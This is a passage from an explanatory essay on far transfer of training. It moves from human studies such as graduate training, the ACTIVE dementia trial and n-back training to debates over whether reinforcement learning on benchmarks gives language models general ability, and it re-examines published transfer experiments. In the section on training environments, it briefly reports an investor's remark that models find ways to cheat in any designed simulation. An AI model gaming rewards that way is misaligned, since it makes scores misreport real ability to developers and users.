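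Fong and colleagues saw their results as evidence that people reason with abstract rules that are not tied to any subject. The results also fit the theory of identical elements, since Thorndike and Woodworth counted ideas as elements, and the same idea applies to slot machines and colleges. In this case, the shared element is easy to name in advance.

Teaching people an abstract rule does not always help them apply it. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but few people find it. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes earlier experiments in which neither an intensive lesson on if-then rules nor a whole course in logic improved performance on such puzzles. A brief lesson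 on obligations, such as having to do one thing if another has happened, did help. People may find a rule easier to use when it matches a kind of situation they already recognize.

Lehman and colleagues also studied much longer training by testing graduate students in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan and retesting them two years later. One set of questions measured statistical reasoning and the ability to spot a flawed comparison, such as one without a control group. Psychology students gained most. The published test statistics imply that their average gain was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of individual gains, compared with 0.3 for medical students and 0.1 for law students. Only the psychology and medical students' gains were statistically significant, and chemistry students did not improve. On if-then problems, students of law, medicine and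 psychology improved, but chemistry students did not.

The pattern matches what the subjects teach. Psychologists and doctors draw conclusions from variable data, and lawyers deal constantly with permissions and obligations. Retesting alone cannot explain the gains, because 129 medical students who took both versions of the test six weeks apart did not improve. However, the students had chosen their subjects, and those who chose psychology might have improved in this way anyway. The retest also included only 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students. In a partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, psychology students gained less. Lehman and colleagues attributed the difference to a larger share of students in fields such as physiological psychology, who improved little.

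Computer programming also involves explicit rules that learners apply to many problems. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Ronny Scherer and colleagues reported that learning to program had moderate benefits for other tasks, including mathematics and creative thinking. As with brain training, the benefits were larger in studies with untreated control groups than in those with treated ones, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. The true effect is probably smaller than the reported average.

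### Speed training and dementia

The longest-running evidence comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 and over. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to a control group that received no training. Training consisted of up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. In the speed training, people identified an object that appeared briefly in the middle of a screen while also locating another near the edge, and the program made the task harder as they improved (US National Institutes of Health, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia*, 2026). The researchers randomly chose about half of those who completed at least eight sessions and offered them "booster" sessions one and three years later.

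*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The hazard ratio in the table compares the rate of new dementia diagnoses in each group with the rate in the control group, so a ratio below 1 means fewer diagnoses. If the 95% interval includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant.

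| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48.7% | |
| Memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training, everyone | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

News reports focused on the 25% reduction in the group with boosters. Marilyn Albert, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2026) that this was a "gold-standard" study. Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, disagreed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. He pointed out that the only valid randomized comparisons were between the control group and each of the three complete training groups, and that none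 of these showed a significant difference. The booster group left out people who had missed too many sessions, possibly because of poor health, while the control group included everyone. The researchers had also made several such comparisons without correcting for the risk that one would appear significant by chance.

The trial's own figures support the concern about health. Among people who completed too few sessions to qualify for boosters, 51.9% later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43.4% of those who qualified. But that gap cannot explain the difference between speed training with and without boosters, because everyone in both groups had qualified and the researchers assigned the boosters at random. That comparison is the best evidence in the trial for a real effect, but it is borderline, with a hazard ratio of 0.81 and an interval from 0.66 to 1.00. Boosters made no significant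 difference in the other two kinds of training. The researchers' registered plan also omitted the booster analysis, which Coe and colleagues say was a mistake.

The three complete training groups had almost the same hazard ratio, although they practised quite different skills. If the reduction is real, it may come partly from something only the training groups did, such as meeting in small groups. A delay in dementia might also reflect better brain health rather than the spread of a practised skill.

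### Near transfer as a predictor of far transfer

Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi (2022), in *Near transfer to an unrelated N-back task mediates the effect*, used three randomized trials of n-back training, with nearly 500 participants, to examine whether training helps some people and not others. They found that people who improved on n-back with unfamiliar objects also tended to improve on a test of abstract reasoning. The third trial, which they registered in advance and ran with an active control group, gave the same result. In Pittalwala (2022), *Who benefits from brain training and why?*, Seitz concluded that people who show near transfer are very likely to show far transfer as well.

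The finding may be useful for prediction, but it does not show that training improved anyone's reasoning. Pahor and colleagues used a mediation model, which divides the effect of training on reasoning into two parts:

total effect = (*a* × *b*) + direct effect

Here *a* is training's effect on performance in the unfamiliar n-back task, and *b* is the extra improvement in reasoning that goes with each unit of improvement on that task. Because the researchers assigned people to training at random, they can treat *a* as an effect of training. But they could not assign people to improve on the unfamiliar task, so *b* may simply reflect other differences between people.

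Suppose that training raises scores on the unfamiliar task by one standard deviation, and that *b* is 0.2 only because people who are alert on the day of the final tests do better on both. The estimated indirect effect of training on reasoning is then 0.2. If the trained group's reasoning has improved no more than the control group's, the total effect is zero, so the estimated direct effect is −0.2, and neither effect need be real. In Springer Nature Communities' *Who benefits from brain training?*, the researchers note that some of their groups showed no reliable improvement in reasoning despite the significant mediation.

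A formula shows when the correlated gains that Gobet and Sala warn about will appear. If X is the n-back score, Y is the reasoning score, and 1 and 2 stand for the first and final tests, then

cov(X₂ − X₁, Y₂ − Y₁) = cov(X₁, Y₁) + cov(X₂, Y₂) − cov(X₁, Y₂) − cov(X₂, Y₁)

The gains are positively related whenever scores from the same session go together more closely than scores from different sessions, with or without training.

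Strategies may matter too. In *Training-induced improvement in working memory tasks results from switching to efficient strategies*, Malinovitch, Jakoby and Ahissar (2020) taught 14 people an efficient method for n-back. After two sessions, they performed as well as 14 others who had practised for 40 sessions without instruction. Most of the successful learners in the second group had discovered the same method. People who are quick to find such a method might also be quick to find a better approach to a reasoning test on their second attempt. A stronger experiment would teach a randomly chosen half of the trainees a method that works with unfamiliar objects and check whether their reasoning improved more than that of the other half.

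### The dispute over pooling

Schooling, a lesson on sampling and a memory game are very different treatments. Barnett and Ceci objected to any single average for far transfer because of such differences. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* they concluded that the evidence for transfer was substantial under some conditions, but that many important conditions remained untested. An average near zero could therefore combine training that works with training that doesn't. In 2019 a group of 48 cognitive-training researchers made a similar objection, arguing that each kind of training must produce its own pattern of effects because it differs from the others.

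Gobet and Sala replied to that group that researchers should first check whether there are any real differences to explain. Their example is a set of 30 invented studies of the correlation between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, taken from a textbook on meta-analysis. A computer generated every result from the same true correlation of 0.33, so the results differ only by chance. Even so, the correlations range from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 of the 30 are statistically significant. Significant results are also much more common in large organizations than in small ones, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that an organization's size affects the correlation.

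The averages for the ten combinations of training and trainees differ by no more than chance would explain. Gobet and Sala also checked the variation among the studies behind each corrected average, and in eight of the ten they estimated the real variance at zero. In the other two, action video games and children's music lessons, it was about 0.01, a standard deviation of about 0.1 in the true effects. On these figures, the null average does not conceal a group of successful programs, but some of the estimates come from only three or four samples, too few to rule out real differences.

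The reply works for the kinds of training that Gobet and Sala pooled, but these did not include schooling or lessons in statistics. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob ran the same kind of check on schooling and found that the true effect varied significantly in all three study designs. In the studies of changes in the law, it averaged 2.1 IQ points, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Barnett and Ceci's objection is therefore much stronger against a verdict on far transfer in general than against one on brain training.

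### What the successful cases share

The more convincing cases involved either years of study, as in schooling and graduate training, or an explicitly taught rule practised on varied examples, as in the lesson on the law of large numbers. Speed training in ACTIVE fits neither description. It took about ten hours, plus boosters for some participants, and the trainers taught no explicit strategy, so its effect on dementia, if it holds up, will need a different explanation.

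Neither feature is enough by itself. Two years of graduate chemistry did not measurably improve statistical reasoning, and the chemistry students had probably had little practice with the rules the test required. A whole course in logic did not help people with the card puzzle, because they had learned a relevant rule but did not apply it.

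## Three views of what benchmark training does to a language model

AI researchers disagree about how far the benefits of benchmark training extend beyond the benchmarks. On the cramming view, developers prepare their models so narrowly for the test that a high score is little evidence of ability at other work. On the general-ability view, practice on hard tasks with checkable answers builds a general ability to reason. On the piecemeal view, models do become broadly capable, but only because developers pay to train one skill after another. Few researchers hold any of these views without qualification, and some have argued for more than one.

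### Cramming for the exam

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case for the cramming view in November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he began with the puzzle that models did very well on difficult tests but seemed to affect the economy far less than one would expect from their scores. They also made odd mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the programmer pointed out the second.

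Sutskever suggested two explanations. One was that RL makes models too narrowly focused. The other, which he developed at more length, was that developers take ideas for RL training tasks from the tests on which people will judge the model, perhaps without meaning to. They hardly had to choose what to train on in pretraining, because they used all the text they could get, but RL needs tasks that somebody has built, and there is almost no limit to the tasks one could build. Sutskever had heard that every company had teams producing new environments, and those teams want the next model to look good when it comes out.

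Sutskever's argument depends on two premises, that developers train models close to the tests and that models generalize poorly. Training close to the tests would do little harm if models generalized well, because skills learned on benchmark-like tasks would carry over to other work. Weak generalization would also matter less if the training tasks were a fair sample of real work. Sutskever was confident that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", but he offered the two premises together only as a possible explanation for much of the gap between test scores and usefulness.

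Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One decides to become the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

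The second student is the better bet because doing so well after 100 hours is a sign of talent, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. A score that took enormous practice is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than the same score reached with little. But the comparison doesn't show that the first student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm, or that they taught nothing useful elsewhere. Thorndike met a similar problem in 1924, when he concluded that Latin owed its reputation to the able pupils who chose it.

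Others who have trained such models have reached similar conclusions. Ashvin Nair worked on OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, before moving to the coding company Cursor. In *State of RL/Reasoning*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he discussed why RL does not generalize beyond the tasks it covers. He was also surprised by how little changed in the world when a model reached gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils.

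A few weeks after the Sutskever interview, Patel drew a broader conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He described a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thought this practice was hard to reconcile with the belief that human-level AI was close. People, he pointed out, do not rehearse every piece of software they might ever need. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in teaching them each skill beforehand, and if they won't, human-level AI is further off than its optimists think.

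Patel's main example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. How the dots look depends on how the laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task will be different. Building a training program for each one would never be worthwhile.

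Patel considered the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge. A commenter on the essay raised a more serious objection, that training in enough different environments might itself produce a model that can work out what to do in a new situation. Teaching many skills in advance would then be a way to produce a model that learns on the job, and Patel's two options would not be the only ones.

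If the cramming view is right, benchmark scores should rise much faster than ability at the work the benchmarks are meant to represent. The gains should shrink quickly as tasks become less like those in training, even within one subject. A programming model might do worse on a new contest with an unfamiliar format, and worse still when it has to improve a large program that other people wrote. Models should do worse than expected on new tests until developers have had time to prepare them.

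### A general ability built on checkable tasks

Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, described the opposite extreme in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In his "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. Burnham presented this as one of two possible worlds and did not claim that we live in it.

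In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), another co-founder of OpenAI, described a process that could produce such an ability. Models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and similar puzzles, he explained, develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as dividing a problem into intermediate steps and going back to try something else when an approach fails. Developers could not easily have taught these strategies through worked solutions, because nobody knows which chain of reasoning suits a given model best. With RL, the model finds what works by trial and error. If the strategies are as general as they seem, a habit learned in algebra, such as testing an assumption before relying on it, should also help with interpreting a contract or making a diagnosis.

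Researchers often quote this passage in support of RL. Karpathy's review does describe the mechanism behind the general-ability view, but as a whole it does not endorse that view, and it provides some of the best evidence for the cramming view. He also wrote that ability "spikes" near domains where answers can be checked automatically, which leaves models brilliant at some things and poor at others. He had largely lost trust in benchmarks because nearly all of them can be checked automatically, so developers can train for them. He wrote that teams inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks, and he wondered what it would look like to do superbly on every benchmark without reaching human-level AI.

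Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of the general-ability view. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview, Patel raised the argument of his December essay and asked Amodei why companies train models to use Slack if models will soon learn such things for themselves. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants a large and varied set of training tasks so that the model will generalize to others, and that it does not aim to teach every possible skill. He compared this to early language models, which generalized once developers pretrained them on a wider range of text. He said RL began with narrow tasks such as competition mathematics, moved on to code and was now spreading to many other kinds of work.

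Amodei's view differs from Burnham's deep world in that he expects little generalization from training on a single narrow domain, and more as the training becomes broader. If a model trained only on mathematics got no better at law, that would be evidence against the deep world, but not clearly against Amodei's view. His view is harder for outsiders to test, because only a few companies can afford training that broad and they do not publish what it contains.

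Patel also suggested that the emphasis on checkable tasks showed a lack of confidence in generalization. Amodei replied that his company already saw substantial generalization from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He gave no measurements, and he was describing his own company's products. He had some doubt about work that is very hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. In the less favourable future he described, many skills, but not all, carry over from checkable work to other work.

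By late 2026 Patel had become much more optimistic about the pace of AI progress. He had previously thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics had done a lot to persuade him. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, they had produced hundreds of important results, and one model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

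Patel expects models to become good at AI research as they did at mathematics, because both fields offer clear measures of success. A developer can test whether a new training method works without having a theory of why it does. Models that excel at this narrow kind of research could then invent better training methods, and those methods would produce broad ability. His argument differs from the general-ability view because he does not expect practice in mathematics to make a model good at biology. He notes that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic progressing about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI.

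He kept much of his earlier scepticism about the models themselves. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he called even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not do his video editing. He also observed that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that these models are now useful in many domains.

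That observation can mean two things. A model trained only on mathematics may have become better at other work, which would be far transfer. Or developers may have applied a training method that worked in mathematics to new tasks in law, finance and office work. In that case the method is general, but each model may still need training in every domain where it is to do well. Patel's other example is of the second kind. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. Others later used it to generate images by training new models on images, so that ability did not come from practice at translation.

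The general-ability view predicts that training on hard, checkable tasks will improve a model's work in subjects the training didn't cover, including work with no automatic check. It also predicts that a model that leads on existing benchmarks will usually lead on a new one.

### Breadth bought piece by piece

Models are also broadly capable in Burnham's other possibility, the "contingent" world, but their abilities are separate, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. They do this work because their customers want models that can do many things. Burnham noted that AI has looked like both worlds at different times. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text but soon outdid specialized programs at many language tasks.

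Published scores do little to show whether a model has improved generally or only on the benchmarks its developer targeted. Suppose two developers each release a model that scores five points higher than its predecessor on the same ten benchmarks. One found a better training method that improved everything, while the other ran a separate project for each benchmark. On an eleventh benchmark that neither had prepared for, the first model should also gain about five points and the second should gain nothing. Burnham proposed a test of this kind, using an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into the training data. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

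Burnham found a slight hint of the contingent world in the scores, where Anthropic's models stood out in the work Anthropic was known to prioritize. He also quoted the writer Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", that is, by adding them to the training. Burnham saw no limit in principle. But if little carries over from one skill to another, developers have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress stays broad only as long as they can fund all of it.

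For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them RL environments. A typical environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, a financial data terminal or a travel website, and one task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a software engineering task costs $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive use costs roughly four to five times as much.

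Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spent entirely on tasks at the usual prices, that sum would buy between 500,000 and five million of them. The start-up Mechanize estimates that the computing needed to train on each task costs about another $2,400, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

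The market was still growing in 2026. In July, Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing AI agents, raised $40 million from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). At a machine-learning conference the same year, the investor Brian Zhan estimated in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that the leading developers' budgets for environments were in the billions. Zhan doubted that most suppliers would last, because models can find ways to cheat in any simulation people design. He preferred companies that take their training rewards from laboratory experiments or working robots. Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500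 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though that figure covers much more than environments.

Spending on this scale fits the piecemeal view well. Developers would have little reason to buy a copy of Salesforce, the customer-records program, if practice in mathematics had already taught their models to use it. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, took the spending as a sign that something was missing. He compared it, in a passage Patel quoted in his December essay, to the era of expert systems, when engineers tried to build intelligent programs by writing down specialists' rules one at a time. Developers now pay doctors and scientists for examples of their reasoning and train models on them.

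But the market can't settle the question. Amodei would buy many of the same environments for variety, and a company that wants to sell a spreadsheet assistant this year has a reason to train for spreadsheets even if the skill would have emerged by itself in two years. Burnham conceded that developers might be buying specialized data even if RL generalized very well. Buyers also seem to look for some transfer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. The founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other abilities, and another person thought that demand for them might be shrinking. These are impressions from people in the industry, some of whom profit when developers believe that each skill needs its own environment.

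Millidge himself does not expect the piecemeal pattern to last. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he imagined a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never achieves real generalization. He thought this unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent in practice.

Patel has a different reason to doubt that developers must buy breadth from experts in each field. In his reply to objections, he described a study he helped fund on why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter and generate text, with little help from experts in medicine or law. However, the study was about pretraining, and developers buy environments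 because they think RL needs something else.

The piecemeal view makes a more hopeful prediction than the cramming view about skills that developers have trained. A model that has practised on thousands of realistic spreadsheets should be useful to an accountant as well as good at a spreadsheet benchmark. Related skills should improve a little. Skills that nobody has paid for should not improve. Making the biologist's slides is an example, because the task is too small and too local for anyone to sell.

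### Where the views disagree

The table sets out what each view implies on five questions that researchers can investigate.

| Question | Cramming | General ability | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training in one domain help in others? | Hardly at all | Yes, even in distant ones | Only in closely related ones |
| What does the training change inside the model? | It fits the model to the form and content of the tests | It builds or strengthens strategies for any hard problem | It adds separate skills |
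| Which tasks help beyond themselves? | Very few | Hard and varied tasks with reliable checks | Tasks that share components with the new one |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | Developers prepare for the same famous tests | One ability lies behind all of them | Developers invest in many skills at once |
| Do the gains hold outside tests? | Much less than the scores suggest | Yes, including in work nobody trained for | Yes, where the work resembles the training |

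Experiments that train a model in a single domain show most clearly whether gains spread to other domains, because the researchers know exactly what they added. They are a fair test of the deep world, but a less fair test of Amodei's claim, which is about training across many domains at once. If gains from training on mathematics alone don't spread, the reason could be that RL never generalizes far or that mathematics is too narrow.

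Broad gains from training need not come from a new ability. A base model may already be able to check its work or plan ahead, but do so only occasionally. Training in mathematics could make it do these things more often in other subjects too. Scores would then rise in several subjects, as the general-ability view predicts, but only up to the limit of what the model could already do. Comparing Pass@1 with Pass@N helps distinguish this from a new ability, since a model that only uses its existing abilities more reliably should improve much more on Pass@1 than on Pass@N.

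The disagreement about tasks may be a matter of degree. If training on code helps with other work and training on competition mathematics does not, the general-ability view is right about code but wrong about mathematics. Supporters of the piecemeal view can explain such a result by pointing to components that code shares with office work, such as handling files and following long instructions. This explains the result only if they name the components before they see it, as with Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements.

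All three views can explain correlated benchmark scores, so the correlation alone favours none of them. Researchers need cases where the views predict different results, such as when a developer neglects a skill its rivals train, or when models take a test that no developer anticipated.

Performance outside tests is closest to what most people care about, but the economic effect of AI is a poor measure of it. Amodei argues that even a very capable model takes time to spread through the economy because companies have to change their software, permissions and working habits. Patel regards this as an excuse. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's entire message history in minutes. Slow adoption could result from weak generalization or merely from companies being slow to change. Giving models real work and grading the results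 removes much of that ambiguity.

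## Whether training in one domain helps in others

The most direct test of far transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Three groups have done this with RL, and their conclusions differ. Huan and colleagues concluded that RL on mathematics generalizes well to other tasks. Hu and colleagues concluded that the gains from RL stay largely within the subjects it covers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found that training on almost any subject improved performance in mathematics, while performance on logic puzzles barely improved without training on them. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the base models and in what each group counted as a gain.

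### Mathematics by imitation and by reinforcement

Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics examples. One copy was trained by RL. The other two were trained by SFT, one on a larger model's long "thinking" solutions and the other on solutions the larger model wrote with thinking switched off. The table leaves out this last copy and gives accuracy in per cent.

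| Test | Subject | Base model | SFT on long solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
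| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved the score on all twelve tests. SFT did nearly as well on the AIME papers and MATH500, but it made the model worse on seven of the twelve. Huan and colleagues had already found that, among more than 20 existing models, those trained by RL kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by SFT often lost some. Those models also differed in size and training data, so the experiment is better evidence.

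Some of the losses from SFT may be smaller than they look. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could score about 50% by guessing. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length about everything.

### The Transferability Index

To summarize such results in one number, Huan and colleagues divided the tests into mathematics, "other reasoning" (the four from GPQA to HeadQA) and "non-reasoning" (the last four). They then defined a Transferability Index:

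relative gain on a test = (trained score − base score) ÷ base score

index for a group = (average relative gain in the group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

An index of 100 would mean that the group's scores rose by the same percentage, on average, as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means that its scores fell on average. For the model trained by RL, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, an average of 175.9%. On the non-reasoning tests they were 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%, so the index is 51.6 ÷ 175.9 × 100, or 29.3.

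Nearly all of that comes from CoQA. The base model scored only 10.0% on this test, so its rise to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%, while a rise of 6.3 points on MC-TACO counts as 9%. Without CoQA, the average relative gain is 8.2% and the index falls to about 5.

ACPBench has the same effect on the index for the other reasoning tests. The index calculated from the table's four rows is 84, slightly higher than the 79.6 that Huan and colleagues report. Without ACPBench, it is about 15. Their table also lists the RL model's average on these four tests as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

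It is doubtful that the planning gain came from better mathematics. All three trained models scored between 65% and 69% on ACPBench, including the one trained on short solutions, whose AIME 2024 score rose only from 13% to 16%. Because that model improved so little in mathematics, the index divides its planning gain by a very small number, giving it a score of 741.5, by far the highest of the three.

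Excluding CoQA and ACPBench makes the evidence for broad transfer much weaker, but RL still looks better than SFT. On the three remaining tests of other reasoning, the index is 15 for RL and about zero for SFT on long solutions. RL on mathematics raised scores by 15 percentage points in science, 11 in programming, and between 1 and 6 on each of the tests of medicine, common sense, instruction following and false statements.

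### Eighteen existing models and three new ones

Hu and colleagues started with 466 models that their developers called reasoning models, and kept 18 that had been trained with RL on publicly known data. They tested each model and its base model on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

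These averages hide enormous variation. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain, and a model that hasn't learned what it practised can say little about transfer. Three models lost more than 23 points outside their domain, and without them the average change there would be a gain of 1.3 points. One training method, applied to three sizes of the same coding model, produced three different results:

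| Size of model | Change in code | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

Some of the scores are also too low to measure knowledge. One model's score on PubMedQA, where the only possible answers are yes, no and maybe, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% after training on finance. Both scores are far below what random guessing would achieve, which suggests that the scoring program failed to extract most of the answers.

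The controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with the same settings, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. None of the three improved significantly outside its domain, and the models trained on mathematics and on code got significantly worse there. Overall, the mathematics model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. The 1.8-point loss combines an improvement in code with a decline across law, finance and medicine as a group. It also counts every question equally, so long benchmarks affect it most, whereas the Transferability Index is most affected by benchmarks with very low scores.

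The model trained on knowledge-heavy questions became significantly better at mathematics but significantly worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning contains the ingredients of structured reasoning. But since the training didn't improve the model's answers to similar questions, its gain in mathematics may have come from something other than the questions' content.

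When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta, its scores outside mathematics rose by a small but significant 1.4 points. They emphasize that, for both models, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change in other subjects by about five points, which measures how specialized the training is. For the question of whether mathematics training helps with other subjects, it matters more that Llama got better at them and the other model got worse.

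### Four subjects compared

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, using 5,000 problems for each. The logic problems concern an island where everyone either always lies or always tells the truth, and there are 36 kinds of puzzle. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of training added to the model's score on each test.

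| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four subjects raised the mathematics score by about 20 points, and logic problems helped almost as much as mathematics problems did. Training on the other subjects hardly improved the logic score. Training on logic raised it from 21% to 98%, while no other training raised it above 33%.

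The science results need some caution because the model started between 8% and 11% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options gives about 25%. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, still below guessing, and the model may have learned only to give an answer the scoring program could read. Training on science raised the score to 36.9%, which is harder to explain that way.

Training on logic problems added 24 points in mathematics, while training on mathematics problems added 9 in logic. This asymmetry is hard to explain by the similarity of the two tasks alone, since similarity is the same in both directions. Shared components could produce some asymmetry if they made up a larger part of one task than of the other. Yang and colleagues instead suspect that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics but very few logic puzzles in pretraining. If so, almost any RL can bring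 out mathematical ability the model already has, but the model has to learn logic.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in succession. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% in science. The score rose to 40.8% when the model was trained on mathematics first, but fell to 25.4% when it was trained on mathematics afterwards, so later training can undo earlier gains. Mixing the subjects mostly avoided this loss. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4% in logic, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone in the same evaluation. This offers some support for Dario Amodei's view that broader training generalizes better, but Yang and colleagues tested the mixed models only on subjects in the mixture, and Amodei's claim is about subjects left out of training.

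### What an active control would be

These experiments all measure gains by comparing a trained model with its base model, which receives no further training, like a passive control group in a study of people. A language model doesn't try harder because it expects to improve, as a person might, but RL also teaches it skills that aren't specific to the subject. It learns to reason at length, to finish before it runs out of tokens and to put its answer where the scoring program can read it. Any of these could raise a law score after training on mathematics.

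An active control would be a second copy of the base model, trained the same way but without the part that is supposed to transfer.

| Control | What the second copy gets | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | A few solved questions and no training | Gains from seeing what an answer should look like |
| Format reward | RL that rewards any answer in the right form | Gains from practice in giving such answers |
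| Random reward | RL with rewards decided by chance | Gains that need no information about which answers are correct |
| Another subject | RL on correct answers in a different subject | Gains that any such training would produce |

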